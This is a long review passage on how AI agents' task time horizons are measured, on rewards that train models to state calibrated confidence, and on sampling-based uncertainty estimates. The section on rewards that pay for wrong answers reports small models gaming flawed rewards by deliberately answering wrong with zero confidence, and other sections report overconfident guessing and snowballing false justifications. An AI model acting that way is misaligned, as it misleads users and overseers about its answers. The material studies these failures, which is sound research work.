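*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. METR recruited people with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and timed them on most of its tasks. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful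 human attempts. A program scores the results. METR now runs each agent six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which the curve passes through 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% imply a b of about 1. At b = 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. They are 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, 2 to 1 at half an hour, 1 to 1 at an hour and 1 to 2 at two hours.

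A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had no background on the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than experienced employees.

### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Growth has since sped up, to a doubling about every 3.6 months according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

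Those two horizons come from different sets of tasks. METR changed the tasks because the old ones could no longer measure the best models well. It had warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. This made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

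The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for error in METR's figures for how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in those figures could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon should be halved, but the growth rate stays the same.

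A tenfold increase in horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the best 80% horizons from 2025 hard to interpret, because they fall in the range where a small difference in ability could produce a large difference in horizon. METR's figures were 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong.

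The trend also applies mainly to work that a program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

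### From 50% success to 80% and 99%

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work people depend on. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizons every 207. METR therefore expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

If the same ratio holds today, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of roughly four and a half to seven hours. Ord calculated that agents would need 14 months, or two doublings of the horizon, to go from completing a task 50% of the time in early 2025 to completing it 80% of the time. At the current rate, this would take seven to nine months.

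Parallel growth means that the curve moves towards longer tasks without getting steeper. Nguyen and Fithian provide some support for this, since curves with the same steepness for every model predicted unseen results better than curves with a separate steepness for each on 11 of their 12 measures. Newer models are therefore more dependable than older ones on any fixed task, but no more dependable near the limit of their ability than older ones were near theirs. On curves with METR's usual steepness, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of its one-hour tasks, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes 93% to 96% of them. This is strong evidence that continued progress improves reliability on a given set of tasks.

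METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and such tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any faulty tasks. If the scoring program wrongly rejected every answer on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

These are good reasons not to publish a number, but they also limit METR's claim about higher success rates. Similar trends at 50% and 80% are weak evidence about the rare failures that separate a 98% success rate from 99%. Those failures may have different causes, such as a misread instruction or a tool that stops working, and may not become rarer at the same rate.

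### Which tasks fail

In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and its behavior fell between perfectly predictable and fully erratic. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Random errors at the same rate on every task cannot explain this. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs would end the same way on only about 3% of tasks, instead of two-thirds. Other evidence suggests that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Nguyen and Fithian treat repeated runs of one model on one task as correlated even after allowing for the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

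The pattern does not rule out compounding errors, because the error rate per step can differ between tasks. If two tasks each take 100 steps, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step on the first and 5% on the second has a 90% chance of completing the first and less than a 1% chance of completing the second. It would usually pass the first and nearly always fail the second, even though slips at individual steps cause the failures in both. "Always" also means only six runs out of six, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six about half the time.

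The pattern limits how much a developer can gain from retrying. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each task with mixed results, its pass@5 over all the tasks of this length would be about 66%, compared with 97% for an agent with a 50% chance on every task. Retrying helps with the third of tasks where results vary, but the third that GPT-5 always fails require a more capable model, better tools or a person.

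### What OpenAI and Google measured

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with a changing environment. Figures from inside AI companies measure how agents do on the work that staff give them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. OpenAI grouped tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need and counted a task as a success if the agent completed it without human intervention. The success rates are also estimates.

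AI's abilities are uneven, a pattern known as the "jagged frontier." Agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. That gap is much larger than the gap between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a manager deciding what to hand over would learn more from the type of work than from its length.

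The results for the two lengths can be turned into very rough time horizons by putting METR's curve through them, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

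On this calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed, whereas METR found that the two grew in parallel. But the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the two data points and depend heavily on small differences between them. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. The doubling of success on two-to-four-hour tasks is much firmer evidence than any 80% horizon calculated this way.

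An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), said in September that the company had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with 35% success on tasks of four to eight hours, because a system that can do such tasks may not do them reliably.

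*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, is similarly cautious. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and reports that some components are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He took 80% horizons for real tasks from OpenAI's November report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He compared them with METR-style horizons converted from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, rather than with horizons METR had measured. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

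Naam also compares the internal figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing by those ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers choose clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to grade them, while real work is messy. He also says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

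He lists three objections to the comparison. One is that ECI may be the wrong index, because it has no built-in scale of human time and converting it to hours assumes that its past relationship with METR's horizons still holds. METR's November results allow a rough check. The ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours at 80% success, which fits a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The 26.7-hour estimate looks too high, because it is about as long as METR's longest horizon at only 50% success. Dividing it by four to six, the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons, would lower the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 22 and 33. So the objection weakens Naam's largest ratios but not the ones for matched models.

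Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. This cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves. Anthropic's agents might still do much better on real work, but outsiders cannot settle whether they do. Naam responds that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. METR has looked at Anthropic's internal data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

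The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some real assignments can't be finished as written, such as when a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong, whereas METR repairs or removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. Suppose that 15% of a company's tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% overall, an agent must complete 94% of the others. With a b of 1, this cuts the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon at all. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes his ratios very sensitive to a few impossible tasks.

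The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents performed as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code well, a two-hour task there might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. This alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. The sample of problems was small, so the correction is uncertain.

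Naam is right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon does not mean agents can dependably do 27 hours of an employee's work. But much of the ratio of 33 could come from impossible tasks and from different ways of counting human time, so it does not show that agents are 33 times less reliable at real work.

### Why these figures cannot isolate model size

Company data show how much of their assigned work agents finish without help, which benchmarks cannot show. But staff usually give an agent a real task only once, so there are no repeated runs from which to calculate pass^k. A researcher may also intervene because the plan has changed rather than because the agent has failed.

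The mix of tasks also changes. According to OpenAI's September report, its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of a given length are getting harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

METR's tasks are more tightly controlled, but its trend covers commercial releases that differ in much more than size, as does the Princeton comparison. METR also chooses the harness that suits each model. When Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs, they found that GPT-4 had repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 and OpenAI's o1 in 2 of 32. This difference may not be due to size, because o1 is a thinking model and GPT-4 is not. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

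*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the compute that developers buy. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or gains in pretraining may have taken over, but time horizons alone can't show which.

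## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Even models with long time horizons fail on some runs. Developers can train them to state how likely each answer is to be right, so that people know which answers to check. But the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, which encourages overconfidence.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If it has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student who bluffs in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for mistakes.

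"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces hallucinations (plausible but false statements) to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but not the birthday of someone it has barely read about. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no mistakes. Later training could replace these inventions with "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

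They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer at the lowest of these thresholds and abstain at the other two.

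Larger models would help with some of these errors. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that mistakes in spelling and parentheses disappear with scale, while arbitrary rare facts stay unpredictable. Much multi-step reasoning is more like spelling than like recalling such facts, because it follows rules. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But the argument about guessing applies to a model of any size, because a better model has fewer questions to guess at but still does best by guessing on those.

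### Objections, and a test of frontier models

Some false statements have causes other than guessing. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made more false claims to justify it. ChatGPT could separately identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so missing knowledge was not the whole problem. A lower limit on errors also does not show that errors must be common, a distinction that an earlier theoretical paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), makes in its title.

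Benchmarks also constrain developers less than the argument suggests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a company can accept slightly lower accuracy in return for fewer false answers.

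Changing the benchmarks also has practical difficulties. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* notes that it would take coordination across the industry. As the 2026 paper acknowledges, people rarely tell a model how sure it needs to be, so a model that behaves well under a stated threshold may not do so in ordinary use.

The 2026 paper also tests four frontier models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. These shares follow from the published scores:

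| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so the models would score lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the instructions stated how the test scored errors, the safeguard improved every model's score.

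Stating the penalty also changed how the models behaved without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75%.

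This is direct evidence that the leading models of late 2025 were still overconfident despite scaling in all three senses. But developers have since replaced all four models, and recalling obscure facts is a different skill from reasoning through many steps.

### A reward for honest confidence

Changing the reward itself is a more direct remedy than changing the tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A grader marks the answer, and the reward is

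R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81, whereas a wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. The model produces 32 responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

It isn't obvious that this reward is safe. A model could earn a perfect calibration score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. To see why that doesn't pay, let p be the chance that an answer is right. The average reward is

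p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right always earns the most. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and one that is certainly wrong earns 0.

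Not every proper scoring rule works here. The best-known alternative, log loss, subtracts −ln(q) when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Honest confidence then earns

p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3 this comes to about −0.31, while a surely wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to answer wrong on purpose. This happens because log loss has no upper limit, so its penalty can outweigh the single point for a correct answer. The Brier score never exceeds 1, and Damani and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind keeps the combined reward from favoring a wrong answer.

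### What the trial found

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, to make many of the answers uncertain. They trained a separate copy of the model on mathematics problems.

To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. The "separate classifier" is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The unfamiliar datasets cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

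| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness-only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets | Correctness-only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness-only, separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
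| Mathematics | Correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness-only, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated near-certainty every time. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was 63% and its calibration error was 37 points, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was exactly at chance.

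That model had not been trained to state its confidence, though. The researchers got a number by adding an unfinished sentence about its confidence for it to complete. The separate classifier is a fairer comparison, and RLCR's advantage over it is smaller. On mathematics, the classifier was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's clearest lead over the classifier was on the same measure for the unfamiliar datasets, and RLCR also needs only one model.

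Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their results were mixed. On the unfamiliar datasets, calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46. On HotpotQA, it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, mainly because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed the same.

The remaining calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, 0.21, is large. It means that stated confidence was typically about 21 percentage points away from the success rate. The model's confidence in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, often added up to more than 100%.

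Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the researchers tried to improve the model's analysis of its own uncertainty by training one version to imitate 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the analysis. This warm-up raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78. But accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.5% for correctness-only training. The researchers suspect that the imitation training made the model forget other skills.

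Another comparison separates the effect of the new reward from that of the extra thinking. When the correctness-only model also wrote an analysis of its doubts, it used more than twice as many tokens, but its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 and used about 20 more tokens than the correctness-only model did without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the reward, not from longer thinking. This supports the view that the training objective matters as well as the amount of training.

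### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Damani and colleagues showed in theory that a badly chosen reward could encourage deliberate mistakes, but they did not catch a model making them. In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did. They trained three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using many different rewards. These are results for Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, alongside the average reward for honest confidence:

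| Reward | Average at a 30% chance | Average at a 90% chance | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.30 | 0.90 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.72 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.31 | 0.57 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier score, nothing for correctness | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

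A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all of these rewards. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model earns more on average by giving up in this way whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss, the break-even point is about 65%. As the theory predicts, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, and some models began answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

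The theory is better at identifying risky rewards than at predicting how much they will reduce accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, the log-loss reward cut accuracy on hard questions from 32.3% to 27.5%, but on another it cut accuracy to zero at every level of difficulty. Rewards that pass the theory's test can also lower accuracy. One that heavily penalises overconfidence reduced accuracy on the easy problems in the second set from 53.1% to 33.1%.

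Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to Kalai's penalties. They consider a model that gets the same question at every possible threshold t and answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. They prove that averaging its scores over the thresholds, with any positive weighting, produces a reward under which the model does best by stating its confidence honestly and does better with a better answer. The RLCR reward uses the weight 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count for more. A developer who cares mostly about serious mistakes could give high thresholds more weight instead.

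### Better calibration without better discrimination

A right-or-wrong grade gives little information about how uncertain a question was, because a lucky guess and a correct answer that had a 90% chance of being right both receive a 1. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues replaced the grade with an estimated probability of being wrong. In March 2026 they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each training question several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used questions with known answers to convert that spread into a probability of being wrong, then trained the model to state a number close to that probability.

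On trivia questions like those in training, the model trained on the new target had a calibration error of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model trained on the Brier score. The gap was much wider on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, at 3.15% against 33.28%. There, the new target brought the overall level of confidence closer to the model's accuracy, but the model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.667 against 0.669 for the Brier-trained model.

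The comparison does not show that this method beats RLCR. Both models judged answers written in advance, whereas RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together. A target based on disagreement is also weak on questions where the model keeps making the same mistake, because its answers then agree and look reliable.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, published in October, compared their method directly with RLCR. Their model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The reward starts from RLCR's and then subtracts a penalty. For a right answer, the penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it grows with the confidence in the reasoning. The models trained on mathematics, and these are averages over six other datasets:

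| Model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| | Correctness-only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | Correctness-only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error for both models and lost less accuracy than RLCR did. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell by two-thirds, but its AUROC stayed close to chance. A model can achieve this by lowering its confidence on everything. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers in a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error was slightly lower than with the full method, but so was AUROC.

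Qwen3-8B was much better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but it had most of that ability before the extra training. The two models are almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Correctness-only training reduced Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.55. This is a clearer sign of harm than a rise in calibration error, because a uniform increase in confidence would not change how the answers rank. The result counts against the view that more reinforcement learning will also make models more reliable, at least when the reward depends only on correctness.

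All the trials of these rewards used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The tests of much larger commercial models, on SimpleQA and at Princeton, measured the models' confidence but did not test the effect of a calibration reward. A frontier model may start with better discrimination and so gain less, or may be more likely to exploit a flaw in the reward.

### What this buys on long tasks

A model's confidence in its final answer can help someone decide whether to accept finished work, but not how to repair it, because even a well-calibrated score doesn't show which step failed. RL-ARC's confidence in the reasoning has the same limit, because it is a single number for the whole argument.

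A separate confidence for each step could show which steps to check, if it distinguished right steps from wrong ones well. Suppose one step in 100 is wrong, and that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong steps. With an AUROC of 0.69, RL-ARC's best result on unfamiliar data, a threshold that caught the wrong step half the time would also flag about 24 of the 99 correct ones. With 0.83, its best result on mathematics, it would flag about 9. Each unnecessary check takes time and could replace a correct step with a wrong one.

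It also matters where in its response the model states its confidence. In RLCR, the model judges its answer after writing the reasoning that led to it. The snowballing experiments suggest that a model that has just defended a mistake may be more confident in it than if it saw the claim by itself.

A single answer with low confidence also gives no alternatives to try. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that Qwen3-8B gives several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, one response gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, the model's three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its top answer was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for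 the ordinary RLCR model. That loss might be acceptable for an agent that can test several possibilities, but not for one that must act on its first answer.

These methods have had little testing on long responses. Damani and colleagues limited responses to 1,536 tokens on HotpotQA and 4,096 on mathematics, whereas a single LongCoT problem can need tens of thousands. Extending the reward to individual steps would also require a grade for each step. A program can grade each step of a running sum, but in most work a grader sees only the result, and many steps have no single right answer.

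## Estimating uncertainty when the model answers

People who use a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can ask how confident it is or repeat the same question several times. If the answers agree, that is some evidence that they are right.

### Stated confidence, agreement and semantic entropy

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. Another is agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Agreement is easy to count when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but harder with free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words.

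Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

In the version that needs only the text of the answers, p is the share of samples in each group. Suppose a shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount, and someone asks a model ten times for the original price. The right answer is $100. A tempting wrong answer is $96, which comes from adding 20% to $80.

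| Ten sampled answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 every time, in ten different wordings | 100% | 0 | Right |
| $100 six times, $96 three times, $64 once | 60% | 0.90 | Right |
| $96 every time | 100% | 0 | Wrong |

In the top row, a method that compared exact wordings would count ten different answers and give an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples. Grouping answers by meaning fixes that, but it can't distinguish the top row from the bottom one, where the model makes the same mistake every time. Taking more samples would not help with this.

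Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so disagreement among a larger model's answers was no more informative, though the models tested are now old. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, and said that the method does not help with systematic errors.

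### When every sample makes the same mistake

Systematic errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 15 extra samples for each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that larger models' remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On questions like these, checking whether a model's answers agree will miss a growing share of its errors as models get larger.

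For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors. The low figure almost follows from the definition, because identical answers have the lowest possible entropy. The more informative result is that asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with AUROC falling from 0.76 to 0.63.

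Other tests found the same weakness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave at least 95% probability. Among these, agreement over ten samples was little better than chance, at 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. More than 68% of the confident errors persisted across all ten samples.

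Longer thinking makes wrong answers agree more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, which leaves the model's size and training unchanged. Each model answered every problem eight times. On one set of mathematics problems, thinking raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. A further check used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and the chance rose in all nine.

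But thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement became slightly less informative, with its AUROC on the mathematics problems falling from 0.95 to 0.92 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For most users the result is better overall, because the model is wrong much less often, although its remaining mistakes are a little harder to spot.

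### Combining two signals

Each extra sample from a thinking model takes a lot of compute, because the model has to reason through the whole problem again. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra samples improve uncertainty estimates. They tested three open thinking models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities (including law and business). When they drew several samples, they averaged the confidence stated in the samples that gave the most common answer. They also tried a simple average of that confidence and the agreement among the samples.

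These are the AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks:

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
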